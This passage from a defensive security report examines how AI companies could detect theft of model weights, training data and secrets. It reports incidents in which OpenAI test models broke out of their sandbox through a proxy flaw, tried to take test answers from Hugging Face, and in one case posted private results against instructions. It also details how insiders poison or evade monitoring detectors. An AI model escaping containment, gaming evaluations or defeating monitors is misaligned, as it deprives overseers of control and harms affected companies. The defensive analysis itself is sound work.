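|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks on the text | 16 | 1,200 GB | 40 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Text must look natural | 0.39 | 29 GB | 68 days | 4 days |
| Replay, upper limit from Rinberg and colleagues | 0.08 | 6 GB | 11 months | 3 weeks |
| Running score, rate missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 2.3 GB | 2.4 years | 55 days |
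| Running score, rate usually missed on Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.8 GB | 7 years | 5 months |

Replay makes the full file very slow to steal, but a well-compressed copy could still leave within months. The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because a company could check far more than 250 answers and estimate q from more than 125. Both changes would help detect a weaker signal, provided the attacker causes more mismatches than honest noise does.

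Small secrets are much harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key can leak in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length in these tests. Such a key can be as valuable as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the model and needs only the key to open it. They recommend keeping keys in protected hardware, changing them when models move from training to serving, and logging every attempt to restore a backup.

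## Can a forecast reveal stolen training data, code or design knowledge?

A forecast can reveal the theft of a large training dataset, but only if the company can subtract its own data copying from the traffic. Source code and design documents are too small to show up at any traffic meter, and people can carry out some design knowledge in memory.

### Training data

A 10 TB dataset is as large as the biggest models, so sending it out of the hypothetical site within a month would be easy to detect. But companies rarely keep training data on a site with such steady traffic. Engineers copy it from storage to the machines that clean it and then to the training clusters, often in several versions.

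Suppose a data-preparation cluster also averages 100 GB an hour, but sends it as 1 TB copies at random, in about one hour out of ten. Sigma for this cluster is 300 GB, 60 times the invented site's. An unauthorised copy would be only 3 sigma above the average, so it would not cross the 4-sigma threshold. The table shows how far the total of a 10 TB theft would stand out from random variation.

| Meter | Sigma per hour | 10 TB stolen in 1 day | 10 TB stolen in 30 days |
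|---|---|---|---|
| Invented site | 5 GB | 408 sigma | 75 sigma |
| Data-preparation cluster | 300 GB | 6.8 sigma | 1.2 sigma |
| Same cluster, after subtracting recorded copies | 3.2 GB | 646 sigma | 118 sigma |

In the last row, the software that runs the copies logs the size and destination of each one, and the security team subtracts the logged sizes from the traffic. The row assumes that these sizes are accurate to about 1%. The log has to include copies that engineers start by hand, and the accounts that do the copying must not be able to edit it.

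A thief also doesn't need the whole dataset. A tenth of it can still be useful, whereas part of a model may be nearly useless, and ordinary lossless compression shrinks text by more than half. The most sensitive part may be even smaller. If experts wrote 100,000 answers of 1,000 words each, their answers would take up about 600 MB, an eighth of the invented site's hourly sigma.

The company can plant invented passages in its data to help it recognise a theft afterwards. If a competitor's model can complete a passage that appears nowhere else, the data has probably leaked. Models don't memorise all their training data, so a model that can't complete the passage may still have been trained on the stolen data.

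### Why small secrets are hard to contain

The 2 MB training pipeline from the earlier size estimates is 1/2,500 of sigma at the invented site. Measuring one laptop's traffic doesn't help much. If the laptop sends 500 MB on a normal day, with a sigma of 200 MB, the pipeline is still only 1/100 of sigma.

A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that it can't do the same with what they call algorithmic insights, such as training recipes. A recipe can exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief can steal a file or get someone to reveal it. Their RAND report lists 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

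The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only the information they need. This is hard to apply to a technique that many engineers have to use. The two highest of the report's five security levels include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the report, these measures would probably disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would. A company can limit the disruption by choosing which secrets to protect this way, since some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks.

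### Google's AI chip secrets

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BakerHostetler, puts the number of uploaded files at more than 1,000.

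In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew the Chinese government would benefit. The trade secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

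A volume forecast would not have revealed the uploads. At a megabyte a page, a high estimate for a text document, 2,000 pages come to 2 GB. Sending them all in one hour would have raised the hypothetical site's traffic by 0.4 sigma. Spread over the 346 days between the first and last uploads, they come to about 6 MB a day, less than a video call can send in a minute.

Google had safeguards that did not rely on traffic volume. It restricted these files to a subset of employees and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. It also ran data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material in outgoing files. The original indictment, which the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises, alleged that Ding converted the material to a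 different file format before uploading it and that the software did not detect it.

Google became suspicious in December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload. TechTarget reports that Ding had uploaded more files to another personal account and told a Google investigator that the files were evidence of work done at the company. Ding signed a statement saying that all copies had been deleted, then resigned later that month. After learning that Ding had presented at a Chinese start-up programme, investigators remotely locked Ding's work laptop. Camera footage then showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China.

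### A recorder in a conference room

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with secretly recording conversations. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found a recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage or trade secret theft, but a prosecutor later told the court that Alfozan's computer held trade secret material, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

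CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege Alfozan modified the recorder so that it could not exchange data with the television, and encrypted its memory card. Collecting a memory card by hand leaves no trace in the flow records. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) lists adding Wi-Fi among the requests that Alfozan allegedly made to a chatbot. It is unclear whether the recorder ever joined OpenAI's network.

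Even if it had, the volume would have been modest. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report citing the Financial Times, says the engineer had more than 160 hours of recordings. At 32 kilobits a second, enough for clear speech, 160 hours of audio takes up 2.3 GB. Uncompressed, it might take up 18 GB, and sending all of it in one hour would raise the invented site's traffic by 3.7 sigma, just under the alarm threshold.

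According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings and signs that Alfozan had uploaded at least some of the audio to Dropbox. A transcript of all 160 hours would take up about 9 MB, much less than the audio itself.

Antena 3 reports that staff found the recorder during a routine check. CBS News reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* that the evidence linking it to Alfozan included camera footage and questions to a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and executives' meetings. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

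### Test models that reached the internet

OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a connection OpenAI had deliberately left open. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* explains that the models could use the network only to install software packages through a proxy, a server that fetches files for another machine. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy's software, reached the internet, and tried to take the answers to their test from Hugging Face's database.

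There were earlier signs of a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used the package server to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, which led to an outage. An outage at a server that test models can reach is a reason to check what those models have been doing.

OpenAI's security team noticed the intrusion as anomalous activity on its own systems, while Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on theirs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

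The models probably sent too little data through the proxy for a volume forecast to detect. A list of destinations that the whole company had used before might not have helped either, because AI researchers download models from Hugging Face every day. A separate list for each test machine would have been more likely to help.

Another OpenAI incident probably involved even less data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that an internal model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A file of results might be a few kilobytes, and software engineers send code to GitHub all day.

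### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, using a technique called distillation. It sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stolen material leaves as answers to a customer's requests.

If the competitor wants 10 billion tokens of answers, it needs to download 40 GB at four bytes a token. Over 30 days, that is 0.06 GB an hour, or about a hundredth of a sigma at the invented site. Comparing traffic with request logs works well for detecting stolen weights, but it doesn't help here because the logs account for every byte.

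The company has to look at its customers instead, for example by checking whether many new accounts share a payment method or send questions that systematically cover one subject after another. A large legitimate customer testing the model may do the same, so the company also needs to know who its customers are. Limits on each account slow the copying but don't stop a competitor who can open many accounts.

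### New destinations and file access

For small secrets, a security team can look for an unusual action by a particular person or program. The simplest rule raises an alarm when an account uploads a file to a storage service it has never used. This rule requires software on the laptop or an inspection point that decrypts traffic, because flow records don't identify the account.

If each of 5,000 employees does this once a year for an innocent reason, the rule raises about 20 alarms every working day. A rule that learns from history can also miss repeated uploads to the same account. In the Google case, Ding's first upload in May 2022 would have been new, but the account would then have counted as familiar for the next 11 months. The alarm should therefore stay open until somebody approves the destination.

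File-access logs record who opened which document. BakerHostetler stresses that insiders often stay within their permissions, so a company has to monitor how employees use their access as well as restrict it. Ding's 1,000 files come to about four per working day. Suppose an engineer normally opens 30 confidential files a day, with a standard deviation of eight, and starts opening four more to copy them. That increase is half a standard deviation, as with the 2.5 GB leak in the earlier example, so the CUSUM with a limit of 10 would raise an alarm after about 37 working days, when the engineer had taken about 150 files.

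That CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 2,074 working days for one employee, or 12 a week for 5,000 employees. The team can reduce this to about three a week by investigating only people who have also uploaded to a new storage service in the past three months, which about a quarter of staff would have done. The real number is probably higher, because file counts have long tails and someone who joins a new project may trigger both signals at once.

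Compartmentalisation makes these logs more useful, because if only 12 people have a reason to open a folder, an attempt by anyone else is suspicious even without a forecast.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that language models could also read the logs continuously and connect events that no person has time to compare. A model could, for example, flag an employee who opened 40 chip documents an hour before uploading a file. It would still produce false alarms and would need access to some of the company's most sensitive records.

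### Content inspection and decoy files

Content inspection compares outgoing files with the company's confidential ones. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each whole file, but changing a single character in the file completely changes the fingerprint. A better method extracts the text and fingerprints many short, overlapping passages, so it can still recognise a document after someone edits it or saves it in another format, but not after they encrypt it. Code causes extra false alarms because much of it comes from public libraries, so the company has to exclude the public code.

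Decoy files avoid the problem of defining normal use. The company plants documents that nobody needs for work and raises an alarm when someone opens one. If 100 of a company's 100,000 confidential files are decoys, a person who copies 1,000 files at random has a 63% chance of opening at least one, and a person who copies 20 has a 2% chance. Thieves don't choose at random, so the decoys have to be among the files they are likely to want.

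A planted password works in a similar way: it doesn't open anything, but any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. The models in OpenAI's test used stolen credentials in their attack, so planting a few false ones in the test environment might have given an early warning.

Decoys cost little, but they need maintenance. Backup programs, search tools and AI agents open files in bulk, so the team has to exclude them from alerts or write rules for them. If it excludes AI agents entirely, the decoys won't detect theft by an agent. A realistic decoy can also waste an engineer's time or end up in a real design, so a few people at the company need to know which files are fake.

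### What staff monitoring costs

Unlike an alarm about a server, which leads to a technical check, an alarm about a person can lead to an accusation. If the system flags three innocent people a week, investigators will examine the work of more than 150 a year for signs of theft. Employees who expect this may avoid reading documents outside their own project, which slows research.

The most useful signals for identifying a thief are often the most intrusive. BakerHostetler recommends combining technical data with behaviour such as travel that doesn't fit the job and undisclosed outside business. In the OpenAI case, the evidence included photographs from the engineer's phone, private messages and questions from his wife's chatbot account, according to CBS News. Investigators gathered this for a criminal case, but a company that routinely collected such material would be watching thousands of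 people who had done nothing wrong, and some of their relatives.

In much of Europe, employers also need a legal basis for monitoring staff and often have to consult employee representatives. A company can limit the intrusion by logging access only to its protected files, replacing names with codes until two signals coincide, and requiring two people to approve identifying anyone. It can also delete logs early, but Ding's uploads began 18 months before Google asked about one, so a company that kept logs for only 90 days would have lost all its records of the first year of copying.

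## What if an insider knows the baseline?

If a detector keeps updating its forecast from the traffic it monitors, anyone who can add to that traffic for long enough can raise the forecast until theft counts as normal. This is called baseline poisoning. An outside intruder could do this too, but insiders have more ways to weaken a detector because they may know its alarm limits, approve exceptions to them, or edit its settings and stored history.

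| Weakness | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| The forecast adapts to traffic that a thief can influence | A frozen baseline beside the adapting one; statistics that no single source can move far |
| Staff know the alarm limits | Rules that still work when the thief knows them |
| Staff approve exceptions | Two approvers; a size and an expiry date for every exception |
| Staff can edit settings, history or meter readings | Separate teams for weights and detectors; reviewed changes; independent meters |
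| Floods of false alarms wear analysts down | A recorded cause for every alarm; no loosening of limits during a flood |

### Who counts as an insider risk

In the May 2025 version of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights and can't request it. The standard, like the company's later report, does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. It also does not cover employees working for a hostile state.

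These definitions depend on access to the weights, not on skill or access to the detectors. A skilled engineer without access to the weights is a basic insider, and a careless one who can request access is a sophisticated insider. An analyst who sets the limits for outbound traffic alarms but can't open the weights is also a basic insider, yet could be very useful to an accomplice who can open them.

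Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, but it still restricts employees' access to model weights. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, explain why and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. These rules make it harder for one person to steal the weights, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop a determined employee who has legitimate access.

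AI agents are hard to fit into this scheme. According to *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, companies control outsiders mostly with automated restrictions, but rely on colleagues' approval and code review to control their engineers, who need much broader access. AI agents that do engineering work may need as much access as engineers and be as numerous as outside users, so a company might not have enough people to review everything they do.

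### How far can a thief move a learning detector?

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) answered this question for a very simple detector, assuming that the attacker knew exactly how it worked and what it had learned. The detector averages past measurements and raises an alarm when a new one is farther from the average than a fixed distance, called the radius. Measurements within the radius update the average, so an attacker who can add measurements can gradually shift it towards a chosen target.

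They measured how far the average could move, in radii. Here n is the number of measurements in the original training data, i is the number the attacker adds, and ν is the attacker's share of all new measurements:

```
detector remembers everything:            displacement ≤ ln(1 + i/n)
detector keeps only n measurements:       displacement = i/n
same, but attacker supplies a share ν:    average displacement ≤ ν / (1 − ν)
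```

If the attacker adds ten times as many measurements as the original training data, the average moves by at most 2.4 radii when the detector keeps every measurement, and by 10 radii when it keeps only a fixed number. Each new measurement counts for less when the detector keeps them all, which makes it harder to poison but also slower to adapt to legitimate growth. The average moved in proportion to the number of malicious measurements under all four rules the researchers considered for choosing which old measurement to drop.

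Limiting the attacker's share of the data puts a ceiling on the expected displacement, because legitimate measurements keep pulling the average back. No rule for updating the average sets a ceiling by itself. With a 5% share, the expected displacement never exceeds about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. With a 20% share, the ceiling is 0.25 radii.

The researchers checked these results on ten days of web requests to a German research institute, using 20 real attacks as targets. The attacker needed to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the target. For one of the hardest targets, the formula predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and simulated attacks failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The detector examined the content of requests, so these percentages don't apply to traffic volumes.

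The ceiling does not protect a forecast based on one site's total. The invented site produces one total an hour, so a thief who sends data every hour affects all of them. The attacker's share of the totals is then 100%, even if the stolen data make up only 1% of the bytes. Capping that share requires many separate measurements, most of which no single insider can affect.

The median can provide this protection on a site with many similar servers. Suppose the 50 servers at the invented site each send 2 GB an hour, with a sigma of 0.7 GB, and the company uses them to forecast a typical server's traffic. If an insider makes five of them send an extra 10 GB an hour, the mean rises by 1 GB, or 50%. The median rises by only about 0.1 GB, and would rise no further even if the five servers each sent an extra 100 GB an hour.

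The median stops protecting the forecast when the insider controls more than half of the measurements. It also adjusts slowly to legitimate changes that begin on a minority of servers, such as a gradual software update, so the updated servers may set off false alarms until most of the others are updated too.

Kloft and Laskov also suggested using false alarms as a warning. As an attacker drags the average away, more honest measurements fall outside the radius and trigger alarms. Their safeguard stops the detector from learning when the share of honest measurements that trigger alarms exceeds a threshold. In their data, a threshold of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. They suggested holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there was enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

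If a traffic forecast has learned to include stolen data, traffic may fall well below the forecast for a while after the theft stops. Alarm rules for theft normally ignore low values, so a team should check those values separately for signs of an inflated baseline. Outages and quiet days will cause some false alarms.

### What poisoning did in experiments

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested a detector that watches traffic volumes, using data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that explain most of the variation across many network links, and raised an alarm when traffic didn't fit them.

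The researchers simulated an attacker who controlled one site and sent junk traffic while the detector was training, so that erratic volumes became part of the normal pattern. The attacker then launched a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic.

| Training data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Clean | 96% |
| Poisoned for one week | 76% |
| Poisoned gradually over several weeks | About 50% |

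These were floods rather than thefts, but both add traffic that a volume detector should notice. Letting PCA use more patterns did not protect it. In 2009 the group published ANTIDOTE, which replaced PCA with a robust alternative. It was resilient to the poisoning and, when poisoned, raised significantly fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA.

A detector's results on clean data don't show how well it resists poisoning. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on sensor readings from a water-treatment test plant. They then added up to 10% recorded attacks to the supposedly normal training data. Detectors that compare each measurement with its closest neighbours got much worse, while PCA stayed relatively stable.

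PCA probably did better here because the contamination was not designed to mislead it. Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack records, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues created junk traffic to distort PCA's patterns. A company that tests its detector only against accidental errors in the data may therefore overestimate how well the detector resists an insider. Ozbek and colleagues also set the alarm limits using clean data, which a company with a poisoned history wouldn't have.

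Deliberate poisoning can also leave ordinary test results almost unchanged. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort network connections into harmless traffic and several kinds of attack. By altering as little as 0.001% of the training data, they planted a hidden trigger that made attacks look harmless, while the model's accuracy on normal test data barely changed.

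The researchers found the tampering by comparing the poisoned model with a reference model trained on a small set of trusted data. In one test, they had tampered with the measure of packets per second coming back from the other computer. This measure ranked only 21st on a list of possible triggers when they examined the poisoned model alone, but first when they compared the two models. The method needs some trustworthy data, so a company should set some aside before it suspects a problem.

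Looking for sudden changes in a detector's errors is a weaker check. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested this on network data from internet-connected devices. When an attacker changed the labels on training samples, none of the change alarms coincided with the altered samples. In one test where the attacker added noise instead, only one of 24 alarms did.

Gradual change can also go unnoticed by a detector that isn't learning. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this in simulated walking and running robots, not computer networks. Hong slowly distorted each robot's sensor readings while a model predicted the next ones, and detectors compared the model's prediction errors with its errors before the distortion.

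Each detector had a sharp threshold rate of drift, below which it almost never detected the drift and above which it almost always did. The threshold varied nearly tenfold between settings of the same detector, but using a larger and more accurate prediction model barely changed it. One fragile robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm, much as a fast theft can finish before an hourly detector reports it.

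A network won't have the same threshold as a robot. Hong's simulations allowed only 700 steps for the drift to become visible, while a company can compare traffic with the same baseline for months, so a slow rise has much more time to stand out from the noise. Hong also found that CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95% of tests without drift because the normal errors were not stable enough, and real network traffic can cause the same problem.

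### A frozen reference on the invented site

A frozen reference is a copy of the baseline that no longer updates. A team can use one instead of running a slow forecast beside a fast one.

Suppose average traffic at the invented site rises by 1 GB an hour every week. A Holt-Winters forecast with α at 0.1 follows this rise, and the average gap between forecast and traffic is only about 0.06 GB an hour, or a hundredth of sigma. The table shows the gap from a reference based on five weeks of clean history.

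| Week | Average traffic per hour | Gap from adapting forecast | Gap from frozen reference | Excess over reference that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 0.06 GB | 1 GB | 168 GB (2.4 sigma) |
| 2 | 102 GB | 0.06 GB | 2 GB | 336 GB (4.7 sigma) |
| 4 | 104 GB | 0.06 GB | 4 GB | 672 GB (9.5 sigma) |
| 12 | 112 GB | 0.06 GB | 12 GB | 2,016 GB (28 sigma) |

The standard deviation of a weekly total is about 71 GB, including the uncertainty in the reference. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations would usually go off at the end of the second week. If the extra traffic were stolen data, the thief would have about 500 GB by then, or a quarter of a 2 TB model.

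Legitimate traffic growth would produce the same table. Adding 1 GB to hourly traffic each week amounts to growth of about 4% a month, which is modest for a successful AI company. After 12 weeks, a site with no theft would also be 28 sigma above its reference. Comparing traffic with the frozen reference can therefore detect growth, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

Request logs can often explain the growth. If they account for 11.4 GB of the 12 GB hourly rise by the end of week 12, the remaining 0.6 GB an hour could carry out a 2 TB model in 139 days. Over a week, that remainder is only 1.4 sigma on the whole-site meter. Comparing traffic with request logs cuts the hourly sigma to 1 GB, which raises the remainder to nearly 8 sigma.

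The company should raise the reference by only the 11.4 GB it can explain. If it copied the latest forecast, the unexplained 0.6 GB would be treated as normal traffic, and the same could happen at every later update. Some of the unexplained traffic may come from a poor estimate of bytes per token, so the team should test that estimate before suspecting anyone.

If data was already leaking during the period a frozen reference covers, the reference includes the leak. The company can reduce this risk by checking the reference against request logs and approved transfers when creating it.

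The reviews also take an analyst 50 hours a month if the company keeps references for 100 groups of servers and each needs half an hour. Automatic comparison with request logs can handle the easy cases, so the analyst can concentrate on research clusters and other places where no business record explains the traffic.

### Who can change the detector?

An insider who can edit the detector could, within minutes, have the same effect as slowly poisoning it by deleting a month of history, raising an alarm limit or marking a suspicious day as an outlier.

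*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that if a detector consults saved examples at every update, a single corruption will carry into all later versions. A traffic forecast that retrains on its own saved history has the same problem. The company can keep the original hourly totals in append-only storage and regularly rebuild the baseline from them. If the rebuilt baseline differs from the one in use, someone has changed the data or the settings.

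Changes to settings need similar protection. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a named team responsible for the most important parts. A company can apply the same rules to alarm limits, holiday lists and the length of the training history.

Before accepting a change, the company can also run the old and new settings on the last few months of traffic, including recordings of past tests, and show reviewers which alarms would disappear. A reviewer could easily miss the danger of changing a "4" to a "6" in a settings file, but is more likely to notice it in a list of 30 missing alarms, five of them from simulated thefts.

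An insider can also change what the detector reports by requesting an exception. Suppose the site plans to send a 500 GB backup on a Sunday, and an engineer asks the security team to switch off alarms for six hours. A 10-gigabit connection can carry 27 TB in that time. It is safer to approve 500 GB to a named destination and subtract only those bytes from the traffic. Anything else sent during the backup still stands out, and the exception expires by itself.

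Two people should approve each exception, and the requester shouldn't choose either of them. In Nevo's illustration of 50 employees, each 98% likely to be trustworthy, the chance that at least two are untrustworthy is 26%, much lower than the chance that at least one is. If the requester can pick the approver, one accomplice among the other 49 is enough. If software picks an approver at random, the chance that the approver is untrustworthy is about 2%. The odds are worse if the same spy agency recruits several employees.

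Random assignment doesn't stop people from approving requests without reading them. If two people each spend ten minutes on every exception, 200 exceptions a month take about 67 hours of staff time, and busy staff will be tempted to hurry. Replacing repeated exceptions with permanent, narrowly defined rules reduces the workload and leaves approvers more time for unusual requests.

AI agents can help with reviews, but two copies of the same model are not equivalent to two people. Readers commenting on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* point out that people in different jobs have different interests, while agents built on one model may cooperate easily or share flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A company should require a person to approve changes to the detector itself,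 particularly those that come from an agent.

People with access to the weights should not be able to change the detectors or the logs. Another comment on the same essay says this is common in large organisations, where administrators who can access most systems often can't access the ones that record their actions. A thief would then need an accomplice on the team that runs the detectors and logs, or a way to break into that team's accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce insider-risk controls at the third of their five security levels and say that the top two could require intensive vetting of staff.

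This separation is harder for small companies. Anthropic said in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. At that rate, a company of 100 people would have about five people to run the detectors, manage access and respond to emergencies at night. It could hire an outside firm to hold the logs and approve changes to the detector, but that firm's staff would become insiders too.

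### Records the insider cannot edit

A company can compare measurements from systems that different people control. For example, one team could run the meter on the cluster gateway while the cloud provider counts traffic on its side of the connection. An insider who altered one set of records would also have to alter the other.

The two totals won't match exactly. Suppose the provider's meter samples one packet in a thousand and the site's packets are all about 1,500 bytes. The random error is then about 0.4 GB in the provider's hourly total and about 2 GB in its daily total, which is less than 0.1% of the day's traffic. A meter that counts packet headers or repeated transmissions will also show a higher total than one that doesn't, so the team must correct for this. After that, a lasting difference of 20 GB a day is a good reason to investigate.

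A second meter also detects ordinary faults, such as the one that more than halved the recorded traffic on the Czech academic network. But it can't detect baseline poisoning, because both meters will accurately count the poisoned traffic.

Billing records help with that problem. They show how many tokens customers paid for, and the finance department controls them. Customers also check their bills, so an insider who invented large amounts of paid usage to cover a theft would probably cause complaints or unpaid invoices. Free users and the company's staff don't receive bills, so the company needs separate counts for them, and an insider can hide traffic there more easily.

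### How much does secrecy help?

Keeping alarm limits secret makes theft harder for outsiders, who would have to guess them, but it helps much less against insiders. Analysts need to know the limits to judge alarms, engineers learn roughly where they are when a legitimate transfer sets off an alarm, and employees who leave take this knowledge with them.

Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a security device should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They note that attackers can often learn what a detector classifies as normal by watching the traffic it protects.

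A company should therefore work out how much an insider who knows every rule could take, and treat secrecy as extra protection. At the invented site, this insider would stay below the 4-sigma threshold, so the company can't rely on it. Even with a perfect baseline, a check on 30 days of total traffic leaves a 3-sigma margin of about 400 GB. Comparing traffic with request logs cuts this to about 80 GB, which is 4% of the full 2 TB model but nearly two-thirds of the 125 GB compressed copy. An upload limit adds protection because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

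Secrets that the company can replace are still worth keeping, such as which approved transfers it will audit each week. It can choose them at random and tell nobody until the transfers are complete. If auditors check 10% of approved transfers, an insider who hides stolen data in ten of them has a 65% chance of facing at least one audit, even if the insider knows the 10% figure. Each audit takes time because auditors must examine what arrived at the destination as well as the paperwork.

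Kloft and Laskov also mention attackers who send so much junk data that operators get tired of false alarms and switch the detector off. An insider might do something similar by repeatedly causing innocent-looking alarms and then proposing a higher limit. The company can require investigators to record the cause of each alarm and let a different team decide whether to change the limits. It should also wait until a flood of alarms has ended before considering any increase.

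### Authorised test thefts

The most direct way to learn what an informed insider could take is to let trusted testers try. Anthropic says outside experts simulate attacks on the systems protecting its model weights. To test the traffic detector, testers can send random data, as in the trials suggested earlier. They should know the alarm limits, approved exceptions and recent history, since an insider might know them.

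Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detector catches 15 of them, its true rate against thefts like these could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The testers will also improve with practice, so their first few attempts may make the detector look better than it is.

The company can also test the people who run the detector. It can submit a fake exception request with an unfamiliar destination and a weak reason to see whether approvers read what they sign. It should use the results to fix the process rather than punish employees, who might otherwise become reluctant to approve legitimate work.

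An insider caught copying data could claim to be testing the detector, so someone outside the security team should keep a sealed record of each test's date, source and size. The company must also remove test traffic from the detector's history, or the baseline will come to include transfers that look like theft. Analysts should treat every alarm as a real theft until the record keeper confirms that it was a test.
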